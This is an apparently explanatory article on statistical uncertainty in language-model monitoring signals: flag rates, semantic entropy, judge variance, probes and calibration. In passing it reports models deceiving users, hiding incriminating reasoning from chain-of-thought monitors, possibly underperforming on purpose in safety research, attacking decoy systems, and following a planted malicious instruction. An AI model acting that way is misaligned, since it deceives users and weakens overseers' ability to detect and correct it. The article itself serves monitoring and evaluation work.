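# Uncertainty estimates for language model monitoring signals, and what the signals can be taken to show

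## What a monitoring signal is and where its uncertainty comes from

A monitoring signal is a number that an operator computes from a language model's outputs or activations (the intermediate values inside the network as it processes text) while the model is in use. Companies use these signals because their models handle more customer questions, code and office work than staff could read. Common signals are the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced, the share of answers that agree when the model answers the same question several times, and a second model's assessment of the reply.

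Operators use the number mainly to infer an underlying state, such as whether the model is unsure, is hiding something, or intends to deceive. This inference can fail because the number is imprecise or because it measures something other than that state. More data helps only when the problem is imprecision.

Suppose an assistant gives 2,000 replies a week, in 200 conversations of ten replies each. A judge, meaning a language model or classifier that labels another model's output, checks every reply for deception and flags 40, so the flag rate is 2%. The rate at which the assistant deceives its users may be different, and most of the difficulties of monitoring arise in estimating that rate from the flags.

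OpenAI reports a similar real case in its system card for GPT-5, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. On conversations representative of production traffic, the monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and about 4.8% of responses from the older o3. Using an internal labelled set, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

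### The kinds of signal

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) sorts the signals that researchers use to detect fabricated answers into four families: token probabilities, agreement across outputs, internal states, and the model's self-assessment. Monitoring for misconduct also uses judges, which may read the conversation, the chain of thought, or both.

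| Signal | Access it needs | What it directly computes |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability, entropy | The model's probabilities for each next token | How likely the model's wording was, or how widely its probability spread over alternatives |
| Agreement between samples | The ability to put the same question many times | The share of answers that match the commonest one |
| Verbal confidence | One further answer from the model | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is |
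| Judge score | The text of the conversation | A second model's label or grade for that text |
| Verdict on the chain of thought | The reasoning text | A second model's label for the reasoning |
| Probe score | The activations | A small classifier's output on those activations |

Access to the model often determines which monitoring signal can be used. Someone who rents a model through an interface may see only text. In a comparison of published monitoring methods, *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) lists probes as needing white-box access to the model's internals, while a chain-of-thought monitor can work from the text alone.

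The simplest probability signal is the average likelihood of the tokens in a reply. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives it as a geometric mean,

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after seeing everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 yield 0.62. Entropy looks at the whole spread of possible answers instead of the one that came out: $H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the model is certain to give one answer and grows as the probability spreads. Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, practitioners estimate the entropy from a sample of replies. What they estimate is partly about phrasing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are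 different token sequences with one meaning, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this mixing of wording with meaning, along with a bias from the length of the reply, among the defects of likelihood signals. Semantic entropy is a repair: it groups sampled replies that entail each other and computes the entropy over the groups.

Agreement is the share of answers that match when a model is asked the same question several times. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7. Kang and colleagues point out that some scores apply to a particular reply and others to the question, and agreement in this form applies to the question. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show whether the reply the customer received was one of the seven matching answers.

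To measure verbal confidence, the operator shows the model its answer and asks it to generate, as text, the probability that the answer is correct. This number may carry information about the model's accuracy, but it tends to be too high, and prompting alone does not reliably correct this, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

Judges differ in what the operator lets them read. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares a monitor that sees only the inputs and the chain of thought, one that sees the inputs, outputs and tool use but no reasoning, and one that sees all of these. The difference matters most when the behavior is subtle. For example, if a model does badly on a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it failed or underperformed on purpose.

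A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on activations from examples with known labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As the model reads a prompt, a layer in the middle of the network produces one vector $x_j$ per token. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^\top x_j$. Another function maps the result to between 0 and 1, and the operator acts if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language model would need for the same job.

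A probe trained on examples labeled "deceptive" computes a function of the model's activations, and the word "deceptive" comes from the labels. None of the signals in the table computes a state of the model, such as deception.

### From a reply to a claim

Getting from the assistant's replies to a claim about its honesty takes four steps, each of which introduces error. The steps are scoring each reply, using the score to decide whether to flag it, calculating a rate from many flags, and drawing the claim from that rate.

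Sampling noise adds uncertainty when a model's reply is turned into a score. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different replies, and a judge that is itself a language model can give the same reply different verdicts. An agreement score of 0.7 from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14, so another ten samples could easily give 0.5 or 0.9. In an example from the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI ran its misalignment monitor ten times on each of 21 transcripts that people had labelled as serious. The monitor flagged them 97.6% of the time, which works out to 205 of 210 verdicts. A transcript missed on every run would account for ten misses, and there were only five in total, so at least one transcript must have received both verdicts on identical text.

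**From score to flag.** Suppose that 20 of the week's 2,000 replies are deceptive, a prevalence of 1%. The judge flags 16 of those 20, so its sensitivity, the share of deceptive replies it flags, is 80%. It leaves 1,956 of the 1,980 honest replies unflagged, so its specificity, the share of honest replies it leaves unflagged, is 98.8%. Even with this high specificity, the judge flags 24 honest replies, so most of its 40 flags are wrong and the 2% flag rate is twice the true prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses the general pattern, in which false positives cause most of the error in the rate when the property is rare, and misses matter much less.

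Many signals give a graded score, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Researchers often postpone the choice by reporting AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

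AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at the threshold an operator uses. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether a probe could predict if an agent (a model that acts through software tools) would carry out a planted malicious instruction it had just read. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one of ten attempts. Gao labels this result as insufficiently supported because the test fell short of the 40 such cases set as the minimum for a conclusive result, though with two more cases the probe could have caught at most 2 of 40.

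**From flags to a rate.** A rate has to be stated per unit, such as per reply or per conversation. The 40 flags give the same rate per reply however they are distributed, but the rate per conversation can vary. A fifth of all conversations contain a flagged reply if each flag falls in a different conversation, but only 2% do if the flags cover every reply in four conversations.

It also needs labelled data that resemble the traffic. An operator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from examples with trusted labels, then applies those estimates to unlabelled replies. The usual justification is exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. If the operator draws 300 replies at random from this week's 2,000 and has human readers label them, those replies are exchangeable with the rest, whereas 300 replies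 to short test prompts that engineers wrote last spring are not.

A monitor's sensitivity can be much lower on long runs than on short ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites figures for a judge that decides whether a web agent completed its task. The judge recognised 84.0% of the successes among the shortest third of runs and 18.2% among the longest. The figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and they do not establish that length itself causes the drop. They do show that sensitivity measured on short runs cannot be assumed to hold for long ones. Kramár and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones.

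Developers' own estimates can also be biased. OpenAI compared the rates of deceptive behaviour in real traffic from GPT-5.4 Thinking with the rates in new replies the same model generated for the same kind of prompts. The rates differed, and OpenAI concludes in the GPT-5.5 card that its misalignment estimates are probably meaningfully biased.

**Change over time.** A labelled set that matched the traffic in March may not match it in September, because users, prompts and the model itself change. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor classified the results by judging the chain of thought. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results at the serious end of the scale (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But OpenAI's *Safety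 overview* (2026) for the same release also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor's sensitivity fell by about half between the two models, the flag counts would look much the same with no change in conduct, so the counts alone cannot show that Astra behaved better. OpenAI does have evidence of a real improvement from tests that score actions, including one in which Sol attacked planted decoy systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

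A perfect estimate of how often the judge flags replies would not show what the flags have in common. Psychologists met this problem long ago with traits such as personality, and they treat it as a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the term to language model benchmarks and defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates errors that belong to a particular question, such as confusing phrasing, from errors due to passing circumstances, such as a tired participant. Combining many measurements can overcome both kinds of error, but only if what the measurements share is the construct. If the judge has a habit of flagging replies that hedge, the flags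 share a style instead of the construct, whether there are 40 of them or 40,000.

Gao sorts claims about probes by the evidence each one needs. The weakest claim is that the activations contain information that predicts the outcome, which held-out test data can support. A stronger claim is that the probe adds information beyond what a competitive monitor could get from the visible transcript at the same moment. The claim that the probe works as an alarm requires a threshold fixed on independent data, false-alarm rates that remain valid in use, and enough positive cases to test detection. None of this evidence establishes that the model has a hidden intention. OpenAI similarly cautions that when a monitor reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether the model behaved well because it had noticed the oversight, the verdict is "necessarily not causal".

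### What an interval covers

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions. That share describes the procedure, not any single range. For 40 flags in 2,000 replies, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the probability after the data have updated a prior, which is a distribution of belief before the data. An operator whose prior is equivalent to 1,000 earlier replies with ten flags would get a 95% credible interval of about 1.2% to 2.2% from the same data.

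Both ranges miss the example's true prevalence of 1%, although both calculations are correct. Each has a target quantity (statisticians say estimand), which is the exact quantity the estimate should approximate. Here it is the rate at which this judge flags replies, and that rate is near 2%. The person who reads the report wants the rate of deception, and neither formula accounts for the judge's errors. More traffic would make the estimate look more authoritative without bringing it closer to 1%. For example, 4,000 flags in 200,000 replies would give an interval of 1.94% to 2.06%.

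An interval accounts only for the errors that its procedure models. For part of its GPT-5 card, OpenAI computed intervals for capability tests with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. OpenAI resampled the model's repeated attempts at each problem, and it warns that the intervals can be too narrow because this leaves out most of the variation between problems.

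When a language model judge does the flagging, the raw flag rate is generally biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the rate and reporting an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the labelled set and the test data. This is an improvement, but it assumes that the judge errs as often on new traffic as it did on the labelled set. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case where that assumption fails, correcting the scores of four agents with the judge's exact average error rates from a labelled population whose runs differed from the agents' own. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time.

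### Confidence and validity

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, draws a useful distinction between confidence and validity. Confidence is "model-facing", meaning that it is what a model or a score expresses through token probabilities, entropy, agreement or some auxiliary score. Validity is "procedure-facing" and concerns whether an uncertainty statement has the statistical meaning it claims to have, under the conditions in which people rely on it. If the assistant tells a customer that it is 95% sure of a refund deadline, that is confidence, and it can be read from a single reply. Validity depends on whether such statements are right 95% of the time among this month's customers, which a single reply can't show.

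Xie attributes most of the difficulty to the conditions of use. Xie describes a deployed model as a stream of dependent interactions, whereas textbook methods tend to treat each prompt and response as a separate draw. Each interaction is a record $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, consisting of the prompt and its context, the model's response, and any feedback from the user or a tool. The response depends on the prompt and the history so far. The next prompt also depends on that history, because people rephrase after a refusal and press further after a vague answer. The operator computes a score $S_t$ from each record, such as the judge's verdict, and analyses the sequence of scores. Adaptive users, changing document sources and model updates all make it hard to justify treating the stream as exchangeable.

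The interval of 1.5% to 2.7% in the running case treats the 2,000 replies as independent. But if deception tends to run through whole conversations, so that the 40 flags come from four conversations of ten replies each, the operator effectively has only 200 independent observations. The same formula applied to 4 of 200 gives an interval of about 0.8% to 5.0%, more than three times as wide. Under that kind of dependence, only the wider interval has coverage close to the stated 95%.

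Xie distinguishes uncertainty about a single response, a calibrated guarantee for a particular score, and validity over the whole adaptive stream, and considers the stream-level guarantee often the most relevant in deployment. The article is a position piece without experiments, but a simulation by Ameur and colleagues provides some evidence for Xie's concern. They recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after every new observation, up to 3,000, as a dashboard might. The intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of 200 simulated streams. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed to hold at all times at once, did so in 99.5% of streams, but its intervals were wider on average at the final look. Its guarantee also requires that the agent stay the same and that tasks be drawn independently. Replies that come in conversations of ten are not independent, so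 the operator would have to treat each conversation as one observation, and start a new sequence whenever the model changes.

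## Putting an interval on the signal for one response

An interval for a week of traffic is calculated from numbers attached to single replies, and some of those numbers have no sampling error. Suppose a customer asks the assistant how long she has to return a jacket, and it replies "You have 30 days." The log-probabilities of that reply don't need to be estimated, because the model assigned a probability to each token as it wrote. But an operator does have to estimate how often the model would say "30 days" if asked repeatedly, because that share depends on every answer the model might give, and asking five times yields only five draws.

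*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) also counts entropy among the signals that have to be estimated from samples. Probe scores, like log-probabilities, can be computed directly from the text, because the text determines the activations that a probe reads. A judge's score also refers to one text, but if the judge samples its output, the score is only one draw from a distribution.

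### Numerical noise in the exact signals

Even a log-probability can change slightly when the operator computes it again. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results differ in BF16, a 16-bit format common in model serving, but match in the 32-bit format FP32.

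The AI developer Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation in results to server load, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with demand. Parallel hardware does not by itself make the result random. In the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a test repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets identical bits every time.

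Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, in batches with other prompts, and compared the ten most likely tokens at each position until the texts diverged. For about 90% of these tokens, the probability stayed within a range of 0.01% across all 50 runs. For roughly 1%, the range reached 5%. The first figure slightly overstates the stability, because about 90% of the tokens had probabilities close to zero anyway. The variation was concentrated at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where several continuations are plausible.

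Fu and colleagues found that logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. A change of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. Monitors usually work with logarithms, though, and the same change moves $\ln p$ by about $(1-p)\delta$, which is largest for unlikely tokens. A monitor that looks for surprising tokens is therefore exposed to this noise, even though the raw probabilities of those tokens barely change.

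The noise matters much more if the operator generates the reply again. Yuan and colleagues had a small reasoning model always pick its most likely token, which should produce the same text every time. They ran it under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. In one case, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore chose different words, which can change the rest of the reasoning.

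Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones, so I would not rely on either direction in an unfamiliar system. To guard against this variation, an operator can simply store the log-probabilities when the model writes the reply. An operator who has to recompute them can score the stored text several times and report the range.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

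Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect answers a model has made up. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues describe the method in three steps in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

1. **Sample.** The operator puts the same question to the model several times. Asked five times about the jacket, the assistant answers "30 days", "You have 30 days", "You can return it within 30 days", "14 days" and "60 days".
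2. **Group by meaning.** A second model checks pairs of answers. If each entails the other, they go into the same group. Here the groups have sizes 3, 1 and 1.
3. **Compute the entropy of the groups.** The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.95$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Five different answers would give $\ln 5$, or 1.61. An operator who can see the model's probabilities may weight the groups by them instead of by counts, but McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions track each other closely on average.

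The entropy estimate depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. McCabe and colleagues, like most researchers, sample at a temperature of 1.0 but generate the answer they are assessing at 0.1. The entropy therefore describes a more random version of the model than the one that wrote the answer. An operator who wants to know about the deployed assistant should sample at the temperature used in deployment.

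The second model can also group the answers wrongly. If it fails to match "You can return it within 30 days" with the other two, the groups become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can raise the estimate, but they treat the groups as given, and so do the corrections below.

### Why a small sample understates the entropy

The calculation above is called the plug-in estimate because it plugs the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. On average, it is too low. Suppose a model gives two meanings with probability one half each, so that its true entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With two samples, the answers match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, because no sample can give an estimate above 0.69 to offset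 the zeros.

The size of the bias follows from expanding the entropy around the true probabilities $p_i$, where $\hat p_i$ is the observed share of meaning $i$:

$$\hat H \approx H - \sum_i (\ln p_i + 1)(\hat p_i - p_i) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\hat p_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

Over many samples of size $n$, the observed shares average to the true ones, so the first sum averages to zero. The squared error in each share averages $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so the last term averages $-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(1-p_i)$, which equals $-(K-1)/(2n)$ for $K$ possible meanings.

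The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. Since nobody knows $K$, it uses $k$, the number of groups seen:

$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{k-1}{2n}.$$

For the jacket, the correction is $(3-1)/(2\times 5) = 0.2$, which raises the estimate to 1.15. The highest entropy possible with three meanings is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so the corrected figure makes sense only if the model can give at least one meaning that the five samples missed. The correction tends to be too small when the sample misses many meanings. It is zero when all the answers agree, and in the two-meaning example it raises the average only from 0.35 to 0.47.

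Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability of unseen meanings from the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once. Two of the five jacket answers are of this kind, so the estimated coverage of the sample is $\hat C = 1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks the observed shares by this factor and then reweights them:

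$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i \ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}.$$

The denominator is the estimated chance that $n$ samples include meaning $i$ at least once. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings, to compensate for the rare ones that never appeared. The estimate for the jacket is 1.49.

### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate has the advantage of coming with its own measure of uncertainty. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over possible sets of shares. It works like adding $\alpha$ imaginary answers to each of $K$ possible meanings. If $c_j$ real answers have meaning $j$, the average entropy under the updated belief is

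$$E[H] = \psi(1+K\alpha+n) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+n}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which statistical software provides.

With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate from the jacket answers is 0.93 if there are three possible meanings, 1.30 if there are five and 1.90 if there are ten. The standard deviation is about 0.15 in each case, so a credible interval that treats the number of possible meanings, $K$, as known would be far too narrow. Ciosek and colleagues put a probability on each value of $K$, based on how many meanings turned up for other questions, and add the variance within each value to the variance between them. Equal weights on three, five and ten give an estimate of 1.37 with a standard deviation of 0.43, and nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from not knowing $K$.

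Ciosek and colleagues also use the probabilities of the sampled sentences, which makes even a single sample informative. For example, if the model gave the exact words "30 days" a probability of 0.5, their meaning must have a probability of at least 0.5, however many ways there are to phrase it.

The variance also tells the operator when to stop. An easy question may need two samples and a hard one twenty, so the operator keeps sampling until the variance falls below a chosen level. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its explanation fits only this direction.)

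### How well the corrections work with few samples

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100. Their own estimator is a variant of Chao–Shen that also uses the similarity of the answers to estimate the number of meanings. It had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, a set of general questions, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on biomedical questions.

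These are real improvements, but a mean squared error of 0.80 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 nats, and a plug-in estimate from ten samples can be at most 2.3 nats. The reference is also imperfect, because it comes from a form of semantic entropy that McCabe and colleagues found to underestimate the true value in small samples.

A simulation avoids that problem, since the true entropy is known. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) drew ten items at a time from 72 artificial distributions with between 2 and 50 categories. Their method estimates the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. It looks for a self-consistent value: if that much probability were missing, a sample of that size would be expected to miss the same amount. The method had the lowest average error of those compared whenever there were more categories than sampled items. When there were fewer,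 it did not always have the lowest error. No estimator of entropy is unbiased in general.

Ciosek and colleagues judged their estimator by how well it detects wrong answers, which doesn't measure how accurately it estimates the entropy. Across three models and four sets of questions, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. Most of the benefit comes when samples are scarce. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the plug-in estimate, and 0.763 with five samples, against 0.734.

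### Agreement, and the price of precision

The agreement fraction is easier to put an interval on. Three of the five answers are 30 days, so the fraction is 0.6. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.88. The five samples are compatible with a model that usually gives some other answer and with one that gives 30 days almost every time. Even if all five had matched, the interval would run from 0.57 to 1.

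The table shows the effect of taking more samples if the shares stay at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The standard error of the plug-in entropy is approximate, and the last column lists the number of pairs of answers that the second model may have to compare.

| Samples | 95% interval for agreement | Miller–Madow correction | Standard error of entropy | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 10 |
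| 20 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4,950 |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many samples, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of samples. For the 2,000 replies in the running example, five samples each would require 10,000 extra answers a week and up to 20,000 comparisons. A hundred samples each would require 200,000 extra answers and up to 9.9 million comparisons.

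Taking 100 samples only for the 40 replies that the judge flagged takes much less computation, adding 4,000 answers. If the operator instead picks replies because their first five samples disagreed, the interval should use only fresh samples, since selecting for disagreement biases the first five.

Wilson's formula also assumes that the operator chose which answer to count before sampling. This is true for the share of samples that match the reply the customer received, but not for the share that match the most common answer, because an answer can be the most common in a small sample partly by chance. If a model had five equally likely answers, each would have a true share of 0.2, but the most common answer in five samples would have an average share of 0.46.

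### Separating the sources of noise

Suppose the judge gives the assistant's reply a deception score between 0 and 1. A second score could differ because the assistant wrote a new reply, because the judge ran again on the same reply, or because someone reworded the judge's instructions. An interval should include only the sources of variation that matter for the claim, so the operator needs to know how much each one changes the score.

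Rerunning a judge can change its verdicts on individual responses while barely moving the average, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on the same prompts and responses, and the overall score moved by about a point while the outcome changed for 21.2% of prompts. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reran its judge ten times on 200 cases per task and found 95% intervals for the mean scores only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) likewise found very small standard deviations over three reruns for most models. Because these two results describe averages, they don't show how much the score for one response would vary.

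Rewording a prompt can change a judge's scores even if the judge scores consistently when the same prompt is repeated. In a pilot with 20 responses, the judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gave identical scores on two occasions, but repeating a fixed prompt cannot show how the scores would change with different wording. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts reduced judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points when the task was to mark answers right or wrong, although the judges' accuracy rarely changed much.

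A small repeated-measures design can separate these effects. The operator samples five replies to the same question, writes four versions of the judge's instructions that ask for the same thing, and runs every combination three times, for 60 verdicts. The model for each score is

$$Y_{gwr} = \mu + G_g + W_w + (GW)_{gw} + \varepsilon_{gwr},$$

where $G$ is the effect of the reply, $W$ the effect of the wording, $GW$ the tendency of a wording to treat some replies differently, and $\varepsilon$ the noise from rerunning the judge. An analysis of variance, available in any statistics package, computes a mean square $M$ for each. The variances then follow by subtraction:

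$$\sigma^2_\varepsilon = M_\varepsilon,\quad \sigma^2_{GW} = \frac{M_{GW}-M_\varepsilon}{3},\quad \sigma^2_G = \frac{M_G-M_{GW}}{12},\quad \sigma^2_W = \frac{M_W-M_{GW}}{15}.$$

Suppose the mean squares are 0.010 for reruns, 0.022 for the interaction, 0.262 for replies and 0.172 for wordings.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A new reply from the assistant | 0.020 | 45% |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | 0.010 | 23% |
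| Wording and reply in combination | 0.004 | 9% |
| Rerunning the judge | 0.010 | 23% |

If the claim is about the reply the customer actually received, that reply is fixed, so the first row does not count as noise. The other three rows combine to a standard deviation of 0.15 for a single verdict. Ten reruns with one wording reduce this only to 0.12, because they don't average out the effect of the wording. One run with each of ten wordings takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 0.05. If the claim is only about the verdict this judge would produce with its present instructions, the wording is fixed too, and reruns are enough.

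The design's weak point is that it uses only four wordings, so a rough 95% interval for the wording variance runs from about 0.002 to 0.16. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* likewise warns that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate of this variance. More replies or reruns would not help much, since they add no new wordings.

The design also does not cover the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1 but with each other only 76% of the time. At its default setting of one generation and one judge, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to differences in how harshly the judges score. Repeating one judge cannot average out these differences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026)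 therefore recommends reporting the effect of such choices as a sensitivity alongside the estimate, unless the operator averages over several designs. For the jacket reply, that would mean reporting a score and interval for each judge.

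## Turning a score into a probability

Suppose the assistant's operator adds a probe that gives each reply a deception score between 0 and 1. The operator can't tell from a score of 0.9 alone, however precise, how often replies with that score are deceptive. The probe may rank deceptive replies above honest ones very well even if its scores aren't probabilities, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would change 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25 but leave the AUROC the same.

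Ranking is enough if reviewers only want to read the 40 most suspicious replies. To predict how many of those 40 are deceptive, they need calibrated scores. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) makes the same point about advertising, where a company can rank ads by uncalibrated scores but can't use them to calculate the expected number of clicks.

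The way a classifier works often explains why its scores are inaccurate as probabilities. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the makers of the Python library scikit-learn, naive Bayes classifiers push their scores towards 0 or 1 because they treat overlapping clues as independent. Random forests rarely give scores near 0 or 1 because they average many decision trees.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, though. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish dogs from cats, because it assigns 0.5 to every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

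### Checking scores against labels

A reliability diagram compares scores with how often the cases turn out positive. To draw one, the engineers need labelled examples of both deceptive and honest replies. If 1% of replies are deceptive, a random sample of 400 would contain only about four deceptive ones, so suppose the engineers assemble 200 of each kind instead. They sort the 400 replies by score, divide them into five bins of 80, and compute each bin's mean score and deceptive share, with a Wilson interval for the share.

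| Mean score | Deceptive replies | Deceptive share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 8 of 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 20 of 80 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 40 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 60 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 72 of 80 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

The diagram plots the share against the mean score, and a calibrated probe's points would lie close to the diagonal. Here the scores of 0.85 and 0.98 are above their intervals, which suggests that the probe is overconfident. But with five 95% intervals, even a calibrated probe would have about a 23% chance of missing at least one. With 99% intervals, which keep that chance below 5%, only the score of 0.98 is outside its interval. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) constructs bands that cover the whole curve at once, assuming only that the true share never falls as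 the score rises.

The choice of bins can change the diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted rainfall forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins. They recommend choosing the bins automatically, with the isotonic regression described below. Their intervals assume that cases are independent or at least exchangeable. If several labelled replies come from the same conversation, the operator should compute intervals by resampling whole conversations instead.

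### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

If every reply had its bin's mean score, the probe's Brier score would be 0.165, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5 (lower is better). Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the problem itself, which here gives $0.004 - 0.089 + 0.250$. Recalibration could therefore lower the Brier score by only 0.004. Most of the remaining error arises because deceptive and honest replies often get similar scores from the probe.

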